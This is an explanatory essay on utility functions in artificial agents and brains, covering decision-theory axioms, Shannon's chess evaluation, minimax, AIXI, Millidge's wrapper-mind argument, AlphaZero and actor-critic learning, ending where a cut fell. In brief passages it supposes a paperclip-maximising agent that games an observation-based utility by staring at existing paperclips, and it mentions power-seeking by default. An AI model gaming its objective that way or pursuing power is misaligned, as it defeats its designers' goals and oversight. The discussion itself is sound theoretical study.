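# Utility functions in artificial agents and in brains, and when results about toy agents apply to brains

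## What it means for an agent to have a utility function

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number or, where chance plays a part, the option with the higher average. Economists use utility functions to describe buyers and investors. Computer scientists write them into programs. A chess program, for example, may contain code that scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A brain has no part labelled as a utility function, and researchers disagree about whether any part of it does an equivalent job.

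The disagreement matters outside neuroscience because much theory about intelligent behaviour starts from toy agents, deliberately simple formal or simulated agents with a stated goal and a known environment. Writers prove something about a toy agent and then apply it to people or animals, often on the grounds that both have a utility function. That claim has several meanings, and in the weakest sense it is true of anything that does something, including a thermostat or a falling leaf.

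### From preferences to numbers

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get from preferences to numbers. Their raw material is an agent's ranking of lotteries, where a lottery is any option that leads to given outcomes with known probabilities. The ranking has to meet four conditions, or axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets them out formally; in words they come to this:

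- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. It prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then it likes a chance of B at least as much as the same chance of A, provided the rest of the lottery is the same in both cases.

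Transitivity has a well-known defence, the money pump. Suppose an agent would swap A for B and B for C, yet would pay a dollar to swap C for A. After three trades it holds A again and is a dollar poorer, and the cycle can repeat. People cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which means accepting a small chance of death for $10, as continuity requires. The axiom looks wrong to many people at first because hardly anyone says they would make that trade. Independence is the axiom people most famously violate.

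Whether an agent's preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness follows, because the agent has to pick something. If it is a judgement that one option is better, the agent may have no judgement about how some options compare, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many economists take the first view and most philosophers the second, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

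Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery L by its expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

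In the Encyclopedia's example, a traveller choosing between three holidays likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. We adjust the odds until she does not care which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. If we had started with u(Amsterdam) = 1 and u(Cardiff) = 5, u(Bangkok) would be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

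If she satisfies the axioms, that one measurement also lets us predict her choices between gambles on these cities that she hasn't yet been offered. For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375, while a 40% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise has an expected utility of 0.4, so she would choose the second gamble. On the other scale the expected utilities are 2.5 and 2.6, which gives the same prediction. These numbers don't measure how much she enjoys each city. A second traveller with the same indifference point also gets 0.75 for Bangkok, even if he finds all three cities dismal.

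The size of the gaps between the numbers matters only when chance is involved. In *Uncertainty and Utilities*, lecture slides from Berkeley, Klein and Abbeel compare an option that pays 0 or 40 with one that pays 20 or 30. Squaring the payoffs gives 0 or 1600 and 400 or 900, which keeps them in the same order. A player who guards against the worst case chooses the second option both before and after squaring. A player who treats the two payoffs of each option as equally likely and compares averages chooses the second option before squaring (25 against 20) but the first after it (800 against 650).

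Real choices seldom come with known probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage used a longer list of axioms to derive, from preferences alone, both a utility function and a probability function that can be read as the agent's beliefs.

### Reward, value, economic value and fitness

Utility in this sense applies to outcomes and summarises an agent's preferences. Several other quantities have similar names, and writers use the names interchangeably.

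In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns by trial and error, reward is the number the agent receives at a time step, and it drives the agent's learning. In some formal work, reward and utility coincide. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines utility over an agent's whole history of actions and observations, and treats AIXI, an idealised learning agent devised by Marcus Hutter, as the special case in which utility comes straight from a reward signal. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) adds "i.e., reward function" when it introduces its utility function. Equating the two is harmless for an agent that by stipulation wants nothing but reward. For any other learner they can differ, because reward changes the agent after it has acted, and the resulting preferences need not rank outcomes by the reward they bring.

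Value, in reinforcement learning, is a forecast of reward. It depends on the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of a state s under a policy is the expected sum of the rewards from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s ]

The R terms are the rewards at successive time steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If a simulated rat will reach food on its third step and receive a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9, the value of its present state is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. One step later the value will be 9. If somebody blocks the corridor to the food, the value drops to zero, although the rat likes the food as much as before. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, replaces reward with utility in this sum, so the value of a history is its utility plus the discounted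 value of the best next step.

The prediction error is the difference between the reward and later value an agent expected and what it then finds:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

V now stands for the agent's own estimate. If the rat's first step goes as expected, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. If the rat finds on that step that the food has gone, its new estimate is zero and the error is −8.1. A standard learning rule then moves the old estimate by a fraction of the error. With a fraction of one tenth, the estimate falls from 8.1 to 7.29. A prediction error of zero means that things are going as forecast, not that they are going badly. A rat that eats well every day on schedule will have errors close to zero.

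Economic value is the worth of a single good or outcome to the chooser, on a scale shared by all goods. People often express it in money, but money is not utility. Klein and Abbeel's slides describe an even chance of $1000 or nothing, which pays $500 on average and which most people would exchange for a certain $400. If u($0) = 0 and u($1000) = 1, then u($400) = 0.5 for such a person, so the first $400 is worth as much to her as the next $600. Goods also interact, so a left shoe has almost no economic value on its own, while utility is assigned to the complete outcome, including both shoes. The idea that a brain compares food, money and safety on one such scale, called a common currency, is a hypothesis and does not follow from the definition.

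Fitness is roughly an organism's expected reproductive success in its environment. Natural selection acts on differences in fitness over generations, and no organism has to represent or want fitness for this to happen. A couple who use contraception, for example, lower their fitness but may be getting what they prefer.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a robot, a rat or a person has a utility function may mean that some function fits whatever the agent does. They may mean that a function of a restricted kind, which fits some of the agent's choices, also predicts the others. Or they may mean that part of the agent computes the function and that the result causes the choice.

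Any agent can be described as maximising some utility function. An early version of Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) contains a short proof. For any agent A, however erratic, whose next action depends on its history so far, let U be 1 for a history in which every action is the one A would have taken, and 0 for every other history. An agent that maximises U then behaves exactly as A does. Commenting on Kaj Sotala's LessWrong forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), a user called timtyler described much the same thing as a software wrapper. The wrapper runs the original program to find the action it is about to take, scores that action 1 and all others 0, and outputs the action with the highest score.

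Another commenter objected that this "enables no predictions", since one has to know the action before one can work out its utility. One reply is that if the agent is computable, anyone can simulate it and so compute its next action in advance. That is correct, but the prediction then comes entirely from the simulation and would be the same without the scoring step. Also, nothing the agent did could have counted against the function, because a robot that did the opposite at every step would have had its own function that fit its behavior perfectly.

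Another complaint in that thread was that utilities belong to outcomes, not actions. This helps explain why the axioms don't rule out the construction. They constrain an agent only if the same outcome can appear in more than one choice. If each entire history counts as a separate outcome, nothing the agent actually does can conflict with anything else it does. People do the same on a smaller scale when they explain away an inconsistency. A buyer might prefer car B to car A for its speed, C to B for its safety, and A to C for its looks. Her preferences are circular unless "A next to C" counts as a different option from "A next to B". The philosopher John Broome allows this finer description when the context really changes how she sees the car. Without some such limit, redescribing the options can make any set of choices consistent.

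We can make a more useful claim by fixing the outcomes and the form of the function before looking at the choices we want to predict. Such a function is an as-if utility, meaning that it describes the agent's choices whether or not the agent computes it. The economist Milton Friedman and his co-author Savage used the example of an expert billiards player who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths, could judge every angle by eye and could do the sums instantly. He may say that he just figures out his shots, but the hypothesis still predicts them, because a player who could not reach much the same result would not be an expert. Friedman and Savage applied the same reasoning to risky choice, and the economist Chris Starmer has revisited their 1948 and 1952 papers on the evidence for expected utility theory.

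Friedman also held that a hypothesis of this sort works only over a certain range, and that the range is part of the hypothesis. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts the fall of a ball dropped from a roof well, but not that of a feather. Similarly, a utility function that predicts how a shopper responds to prices may not predict how she treats her children.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) bases its theory on an as-if assumption. The paper assumes that there is a single function on final outcomes whose expected value the agent's strategy maximises in every decision tree, meaning every branching sequence of choices and chance events that leads to those outcomes. This assumption does not concern the agent's inner workings, but it does limit the agent's choices. An agent would violate it if no single function could fit its choices in two different trees.

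The remaining claim, about mechanism, is that the agent contains an explicit utility function, an identifiable part that it consults when it chooses. An agent can play well without one. Klein and Abbeel mention a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe, which lists a move for each position and contains no utilities or probabilities. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, where it defines the problem that the designer has to solve. They write that a copy inside the agent is "by no means required".

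If the lookup table makes the same moves as a program that searches ahead and scores the final positions, no record of their games will distinguish them. An engineer can still tell them apart by modifying them. Changing one number in the program, so that a draw scores higher than a win, makes it play for draws from every position. The table has no such number, so the engineer would have to rewrite it entry by entry to get the same change. The table's preference for winning is an example of implicit values, which are preferences that show in what an agent does even though no single part of it stores or computes them all.

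An agent can also have an explicit utility function that predicts its choices poorly. In a game, the agent's planner, the part that turns beliefs and goals into actions, may search only two moves ahead and blunder into losses that the utility function scores at −1. An observer who assumed the agent played perfectly would infer the wrong preferences from those games.

### Two arguments on LessWrong

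Sotala's post set off an argument in which people defended one of these claims against attacks on another. He granted at the start that some "insanely complex" function could in principle model a person's preferences, but he doubted that this was a good way to think about people, as opposed to machines designed to be stable and predictable. As an alternative, he described decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993.

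His illustration has two options. A pays 200 in one state, S1, and −200 in another, S2. B pays −500 in S1 and 500 in S2. Someone who gives S1 a probability of 40% and maximises expected utility will always pick B, because its expected payoff is 100, compared with −40 for A. In decision field theory, her attention drifts between the two states, and A looks better whenever S1 gets more than half of her attention. These momentary preferences add up until one option reaches a threshold, so she sometimes picks A. The theory describes the process of choosing but still relies on fixed payoffs, which Sotala counted as a fault. It is therefore more an account of how a brain might use utilities unsteadily than a rival to them.

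One reply, from economics, argued that very simple assumptions about what people want predict that they buy less when prices rise, and that a more complicated model is justified only if it predicts better. This is a defence of as-if utility, and Sotala accepted it within that limit. Timtyler instead offered the wrapper as proof that the function need not be complex. Sotala agreed that one could build it but asked what anyone would gain. Timtyler answered that a common format lets one compare different agents, such as a human and a machine. But the wrapper gives every agent a 1 for whatever it does, so it provides nothing to compare. Timtyler also guessed that critics disliked thinking of their own brains as expected utility maximisers, but that description is a claim about mechanism, which the wrapper cannot support.

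A similar confusion arose in the discussion under Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a later post on the same forum. Cannell argues that general-purpose machinery in the brain learns nearly all of our mental abilities. He defines such a machine by a prior over possible models, "an initial utility function" and a learning algorithm. He later equates the utility function with the reward system, so he is using the term for the signal that drives learning. The adult brain may or may not use that signal to make choices.

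In the comments, a critic reported that people who build practical AI systems generally do not use utility-based designs, except as a small component of something larger. His opponent replied that nearly all recent machine-learning systems train on an objective function, and that DeepMind's Atari-playing agent works well. Both statements can be true, because the critic meant a part that the system consults when it acts, while his opponent meant the measure used in training, which is closer to Russell and Subramanian's external function. The opponent then granted that the brain does not appear to have a single-axis von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, but added that his own notion was loose enough to include whatever the brain does. A notion that loose amounts to the function that fits anything, so no experiment on a brain could count against it.

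## Game-playing agents with a written utility function

In a classical board-game program, the utility function is a few lines of code that any programmer can find. A tic-tac-toe program, for example, has one routine for the rules, which lists the legal moves in any position and produces the position that follows each one. Another routine, the terminal test, checks for three in a row or a full board. When the game is over, the program scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and these scores are its utility function.

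The function scores only finished games, so to choose a move during a game, the program uses a search procedure called minimax. It generates every position it could move to, every position the opponent could then reach, and so on until every line of play has ended. Then it works backwards from the final scores. A position where the program moves next gets the highest score among the positions that can follow it, and a position where the opponent moves next gets the lowest, because a good opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose that after move A the opponent can choose between a reply that makes the program lose and one that lets it win, while after move B every reply leads to a draw. Move A gets −1 and move B gets 0, so the program plays B.

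In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) split a chess program into ten parts. The first eight, T0 to T7, contain the rules. T0 makes a move on a stored board, T1 to T6 list the moves of each type of piece, and T7 combines these into a list of all legal moves. T8 scores a position, and T9, the master program, chooses a move by maximising and minimising over the scores. With T0 to T7 alone, a machine can play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against that strategy and could generally checkmate it in four or five moves.

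### When only the order of the scores matters

The payoffs from Klein and Abbeel that illustrated the size of utility gaps also form a small game tree. The program moves left or right. The left branch ends in 0 or 40, and the right branch in 20 or 30. If an opponent picks the ending, a program using minimax moves right, because the worst case there is 20 rather than 0. If a coin toss decides the ending, the program should average the payoffs, and it still moves right, because the average there is 25 rather than 20. Search that averages over chance events is called expectimax.

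Squaring the payoffs, as before, switches expectimax to the left move and leaves minimax on the right. Squaring these numbers keeps them in the same order, so at every level of the tree minimax passes upward the square of the number it passed before, and it chooses the same move. Expectimax also uses averages, and squaring the payoffs doesn't generally square their average. For example, the average of 0 and 40 is 20, whose square is 400, but the average of 0 and 1600 is 800.

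A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its numbers matters, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter too. Minimax needs only an ordinal function. If a draw counted 1 and a loss 0, a perfect chess program would play the same moves whether a win counted 2 or 100. For the same reason, someone watching the program could learn how it ranks the three results but not how much better a win is than a draw.

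Suppose, though, that the programmer models a fallible opponent, and the program must choose between a certain draw and a risky line that wins 40% of the time and loses otherwise. With scores of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the risky line has an expected score of −0.2, so the program takes the draw. If a win counts 3, the expected score is 0.6 and the program chooses the risky line. The programmer therefore has to decide how many losses a win is worth, which was unnecessary with minimax. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns cardinal functions of this kind.

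### Shannon's stand-in for the result

Chess has too many possible games for a machine to search them all. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He also considered a dictionary that listed the right move for every position, but it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

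The search therefore has to stop at positions where nobody has won yet, and the program needs some number to give them. Shannon offered a formula, which looks like this if Δ stands for White's count minus Black's:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

On the left, P is the position. On the right, K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves a side has. If White is a bishop ahead but two pawns behind, with one more doubled pawn than Black and ten fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, slightly in Black's favour. Shannon gave the formula only as an illustration and called the 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates. The king's 200 represents checkmate, and any number larger than all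 the other terms together would do.

The function f, which T8 computes and T9 uses, is a guess about who will win. It is closer to value in reinforcement learning, which is a forecast of later reward, than to a utility function on final outcomes. An exact evaluation would take only three values, for won, drawn and lost positions. Between two perfect players, being a pawn up in a won position is as good as being a queen up. The graded scale is useful because real players make mistakes, and a queen's lead is easier to turn into a win than a pawn's.

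The difference shows when a program of this type sacrifices a queen because its search has found a checkmate a few moves later. The formula can also badly misjudge a position. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to take one back, f puts White 9 points ahead in a level game. To avoid this, Shannon suggested searching each line until the exchanges were over. He defined a function g(P) that is 1 while, for example, a piece is under attack by a less valuable one, and the search would continue until g reached 0, for at least two moves and at most ten or so.

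Changing the coefficients changes how the program plays. Shannon wrote that heavier penalties for positional weaknesses make it a positional player, though its goal is still to win. He suggested that a higher-level program could vary the coefficients and keep the ones that won the most games. That program would then use game results to evaluate f. Later game programs learned their evaluation functions, sometimes using neural networks.

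### World model, planner and utility function

The same division into parts also works outside games. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (Beren Millidge, 2022) sets it out in a few lines of Python. The agent uses an observation to update its estimate of the state of the world, generates possible plans, and simulates the results of each with a world model. A utility function scores every simulated future, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest score. Millidge calls this kind of agent a wrapper mind because its other parts are wrapped around a goal that never changes. The parts are modules, so any planner will work with any utility function whose inputs and outputs fit. In Shannon's program, T0 to T7 are the world model, T8 supplies the scores and T9 is the planner.

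This design saves the programmer from listing what to do in every situation. *Utilities and rationality*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a robot that should buy milk unless there is milk already, it is 2 a.m., there is a hurricane, or zombies are attacking. With a utility function, the programmer scores the outcomes, and the search works out what to do in each case.

A simple test of whether an agent has an explicit utility function is to put a minus sign in front of the function and change nothing else. In the tree with chance endings, the averages become −20 for left and −25 for right, so the program now goes left instead of right. A chess program with its scores reversed will use the same rules and search depth to pick moves that lead toward its own checkmate.

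With minimax, the program still goes right after the signs are reversed, because the worst endings are now −40 on the left and −30 on the right. Minimax uses the function once for the program's goal and once, reversed, for the opponent's, so changing the signs reverses both goals. The program now seeks low original payoffs, but the search treats the opponent as choosing high ones, 40 on the left and 30 on the right, and 30 is the lower of those. To model an ordinary opponent, the engineer has to give that opponent a separate copy of the original function. The opponent would then choose 0 on the left and 20 on the right, and a program that seeks low payoffs would go left.

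Shannon's dictionary of moves, like the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, would have no utility function to negate. Many trained systems are also hard to alter this way. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum summary of another post by Millidge, notes that agents which learn a policy directly from reward lack a clean division between the utility function and the rest of the agent, and that their policies may do badly under a different reward.

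### AIXI

A chess program starts with the rules of its world. AIXI starts with almost nothing. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as acting in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ. This goes on until its last cycle, m. The simplest version fits on one line:

aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

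At the right of the equation, each q is a computer program that might be generating everything AIXI perceives, and U is a universal computer that runs it. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the whole sequence of observations and rewards, past and imagined. A program of length ℓ(q) bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simpler worlds count for more. The square bracket contains the total future reward. The alternating maxima and sums are an expectimax search over the rest of AIXI's life, which picks the best action at each of AIXI's turns and averages over what the world might send back.

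Suppose two programs still fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. If pressing a button brings a reward of 1 in the shorter program's world and −5 in the other, the average is (4 × 1 − 5)/5 = −0.2, and AIXI would prefer an action that brings 0 for certain. If the −5 were −3, the average would be 0.2 and AIXI would press the button. The choice changes even though the outcomes are ranked the same way, so AIXI, like any agent that averages rewards, needs them to be cardinal.

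No computer can run AIXI. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better guesses at its next action, but there is no general way to tell when a guess is final. Simplified versions do run, and one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes the full agent as incomputable. It calls AIXI an upper bound on intelligence, according to a measure that is built around AIXI and is also incomputable.

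AIXI has a reward channel because its designer can't specify the goal in advance. Hutter writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his introduction to the theory, that except in special cases "we know neither the utility function nor the environment". Another difficulty is that a function that scores chess positions needs a board to refer to, while AIXI's possible worlds are arbitrary programs, and no two are guaranteed to contain the same objects. They do share the stream of inputs to the agent, which can carry the reward. In a chess game, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. For a household robot, Hutter suggests a mixture of battery level, the condition of its body and rewards from a teacher.

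Whether AIXI has a utility function depends on what the function scores. Millidge uses AIXI as the standard example of an agent with a fixed utility function, but a commenter on his post objected that it has only a reward channel. AIXI does have an explicit function over its inputs, because it uses the fixed rule "add up the rewards", but it has no function over states of the world, because the rule that checkmate earns +1 is outside the agent.

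*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes the sum of rewards to any continuous utility function over the agent's history. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to the utility. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent might gain more the longer it waits to take a one-time action, but get nothing if it waits forever. Any plan to act at a given step is then worse than a plan to act one step later.

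A history still contains only what the agent has done and perceived. A commenter on *Universal agents and utility functions*, a LessWrong post that proposes the same kind of replacement, objected that defining a utility function over states of the outside world would be much harder. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* tries to meet this objection by scoring the agent's actions together with the program that runs the world, so the function covers something outside the agent's senses. But whoever writes the function would need a rule for finding what they care about, such as happiness or paperclips, in any possible program.

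### Why board games are easy, and Millidge's argument

Chess avoids these problems. Shannon chose it partly because the problem is "sharply defined" in both its moves and its goal. He stored the board as 64 whole numbers between −6 and 6, one for each square, with a few more for details such as castling. The possible results are known before the first game, and a short routine can check for checkmate without error. The terms that describe the game, such as "bishop", also remain valid however much a program learns about chess.

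The player is also outside the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and is smaller than it. AIXI is a formal model of an agent like Alexei. Emmy may find that her goal uses concepts that don't match the real world, which the paper calls an ontological crisis.

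Millidge argues that for most real-world goals, nobody could write the utility function. A wrapper mind needs what he calls a utility oracle, a built-in function that gives a consistent score to any state of the world the mind might consider. He tests the idea on an agent with a goal that is easy to put into words, which is to make as many paperclips as possible everywhere it can ever reach. The function's output is a number of paperclips, but it is hard to decide what its input should be.

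One choice is to define the utility function over the agent's observations. The designers would then have to know what a region of space full of paperclips looks like. The agent would get no credit for paperclips out of view, so it would do best to keep looking at the ones it had and never look away to make more. If it replaced its cameras with better sensors, the old function would no longer fit the new inputs.

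The other choice is to define the utility function over the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world. This estimate can include paperclips the agent isn't currently observing, and it can survive a change of sensors. But the agent keeps learning, and if a new theory changes how it represents the world, a function written for the old representation may score the wrong things or nothing. Even if the representation eventually settled, the designers would have to know in advance how a system far more capable than they are would represent a paperclip.

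Millidge concludes that capable agents will have to learn their utility functions from examples, as they learn everything else, and that experience will therefore change their goals. He admits he can't prove this. His example is also extreme, because the goal covers all of reachable space and the agent rebuilds its own concepts. A warehouse robot with a fixed map and a barcode scanner is much closer to a chess program.

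Hibbard (2012) had already proposed a middle way, defining utility in terms of structures that the agent finds in its learned model of the world. The designer has to assume that such structures will be there, so the method won't work in every environment, but Hibbard thought it should work for agents that people build to act in the physical world. The proposal weakens the claim of impossibility, though the designer must still specify how to recognise the right structure, which is the difficulty Millidge identifies.

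Millidge also answers the money-pump argument that an agent without a consistent utility function will lose everything to a clever trader. He replies that keeping preferences consistent across a complicated world takes a great deal of computation, and so does finding the sequence of trades that would exploit a small inconsistency. An agent can also stop trading with anyone it keeps losing to. The money-pump argument still holds for an agent with unlimited time to think, and for a simple cycle among three goods that any trader could spot.

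Millidge's most disputed prediction is that an agent whose learned utility function is wrong will act incoherently. A planner that searches hard for high scores tends to find plans that the function overrates, so he expects its actions to be based on noise, which would limit how much it could achieve. A commenter objected that an agent making the best choice by any utility function acts coherently, so an agent with a broken function would more likely pursue some bizarre goal steadily. The commenter's argument is stronger for a fixed function, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require preferences to be sensible. Millidge's prediction is more plausible if the function keeps changing as the agent learns, or if it is so jagged that tiny differences between situations reverse the choice, an exception the commenter partly allowed.

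The same commenter accepted that utility functions need to be learned, but suggested that engineers could still keep the learned function in a separate module, which would make the agent somewhat less efficient. Millidge's argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about who writes the function, not where the agent stores it. No programmer would have written down such an agent's goals, but an engineer could still reverse them by putting a minus sign in front of the function.

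## Artificial agents that learn their values

Many learning agents have no separate module that holds a utility function. Some learn to forecast how a game will end and use that forecast to choose their moves. Others learn only a policy, and after training they can act without forecasting reward. Researchers disagree about whether brains work the same way.

### AlphaZero's forecast

Programmers spent decades refining evaluation formulas like Shannon's by hand. But according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn from recorded games or from games against themselves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go entirely from games against itself. DeepMind used the same design for all three games but trained a separate copy for each.

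In place of the formula, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ stands for the parameters. The network outputs p, a list that gives a probability to each move, and v, a number that estimates the expected result for the player to move, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A v of 0.2 could mean either that the player would win 20% of such games and draw the rest, or that the player would win 60% and lose 40%. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go, estimated the probability of winning instead, because it treated every game as a win or a loss. AlphaZero allows for draws, and scoring them 0 makes a certain draw as good as an even chance of a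 win or a loss.

AlphaZero runs a search before each move instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search consists of many short simulated games from the current position. At every step of a simulation, the search favours moves that have a high p, that have led to positions with a high v so far, and that it hasn't tried often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the running average for each move that led there. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, the program uses the real score from the rules instead of v. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move.

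The search returns a second list of probabilities, π, based on how often it tried each move. If 600 of the 800 simulations began with move A and 200 with move B, π is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. During training, AlphaZero picks its move at random with these probabilities. In matches, it always plays the move the search tried most often.

When a training game is over, the rules supply the result z, and the program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this loss:

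l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and raising v to 0.3 would lower it to 0.49. Over many games, the v that minimises squared error is the average result, so v estimates an expectation. The middle term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. If p gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each, this term is 0.69, and it reaches its minimum of 0.56 when p matches π. The last term penalises large parameters, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

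The network learns to predict what the search would recommend, and better predictions improve the next search. After nine hours of training and 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

The search averages v over all the positions it reaches after a move, whereas minimax carries one position's score up to the top of the tree. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because a neural network makes occasional large errors. Minimax tends to pass the largest error upward, since an overrated position looks like the best one available. Averaging lets many of these errors cancel. Millidge predicts that a planner with a learned utility function will seek out outcomes that the function overrates. AlphaZero's planner also uses a learned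 function, yet it plays superb chess, partly because no single score has much effect on its choice of move. AlphaZero also gets a correct result at the end of every training game, and Millidge's paperclip maker would have no equivalent.

AlphaZero still has a utility function, the code that scores finished games, but the trained program rarely uses it early in a game because few simulations reach the end. Suppose an engineer reversed the sign of the final scores without changing the network. The program would probably play the opening and build its position as well as before, since the network's outputs p and v still reflect the old rule. Near the end, when its simulations began to reach checkmate, it would start to avoid the checkmates it had prepared. The engineer would have to retrain the network under the reversed rule to get a program that tries to lose from the first move.

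### Actors that need no critic

AlphaZero compares forecasts whenever it moves, and so do simpler agents that learn action values. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, define the value of an action, Q(s, a), like the value of a state, except that the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. At a fork where Q is 8.1 for left and 5 for right, the agent goes left. If an engineer negated the two numbers, it would go right. These agents have numbers for their options when they choose, but the numbers are forecasts of reward. If somebody moves the food from the left arm to the right, the agent will keep going left until it learns new values.

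Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, changes the parameters after each action by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is now the agent's own probability of taking action a in state s, G is the reward that followed and α is a small step size. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. A large reward therefore makes the action a lot more likely in similar situations, a small reward makes it slightly more likely, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

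A robot at a fork keeps one number for left, h(left), and one for right, h(right), both starting at 0. Its chance of going left is e^h(left) / (e^h(left) + e^h(right)), which starts at one half. It goes left and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.4, the rule raises h(left) by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 and lowers h(right) by the same amount, so the chance of going left rises to about 60%. The robot stores only this stronger tendency to go left, not the fact that going left gave a reward of 1.

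This simple rule is slow because it strengthens any action that is followed by a positive reward, even one that is lower than usual. A common improvement is to subtract a baseline from the reward, usually the reward the agent expects in that situation. If the robot usually gets 1.5 at this fork, a reward of 1 for going left counts as −0.5, and its chance of going left falls from 50% to about 45%.

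In actor-critic learning, the actor is the policy, and the critic learns the value of each state, which serves as the baseline. If the critic estimates the current state's value at 8.1, and the actor's next step brings no reward but leads to a state with an estimated value of 9.5, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the prediction error is 0.9 × 9.5 − 8.1 = 0.45. Because the error is positive, the learning rule makes that step more likely next time. The same error is also used to correct the critic's estimate.

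Deleting the critic in the middle of training would stop the actor from learning properly, but deleting it after training would not change the actor's behavior, because the actor computes action probabilities from the situation without using the critic. Flipping the sign of the reward after training would also have no effect. The trained actor's values are implicit, like those of the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, except that a learning process filled in the entries and a network compresses them.

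In one idealised case, an observer could work some of the values back out of the policy. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, cite a result for agents that maximise reward while also keeping their choices as varied as possible. For the best such policy,

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

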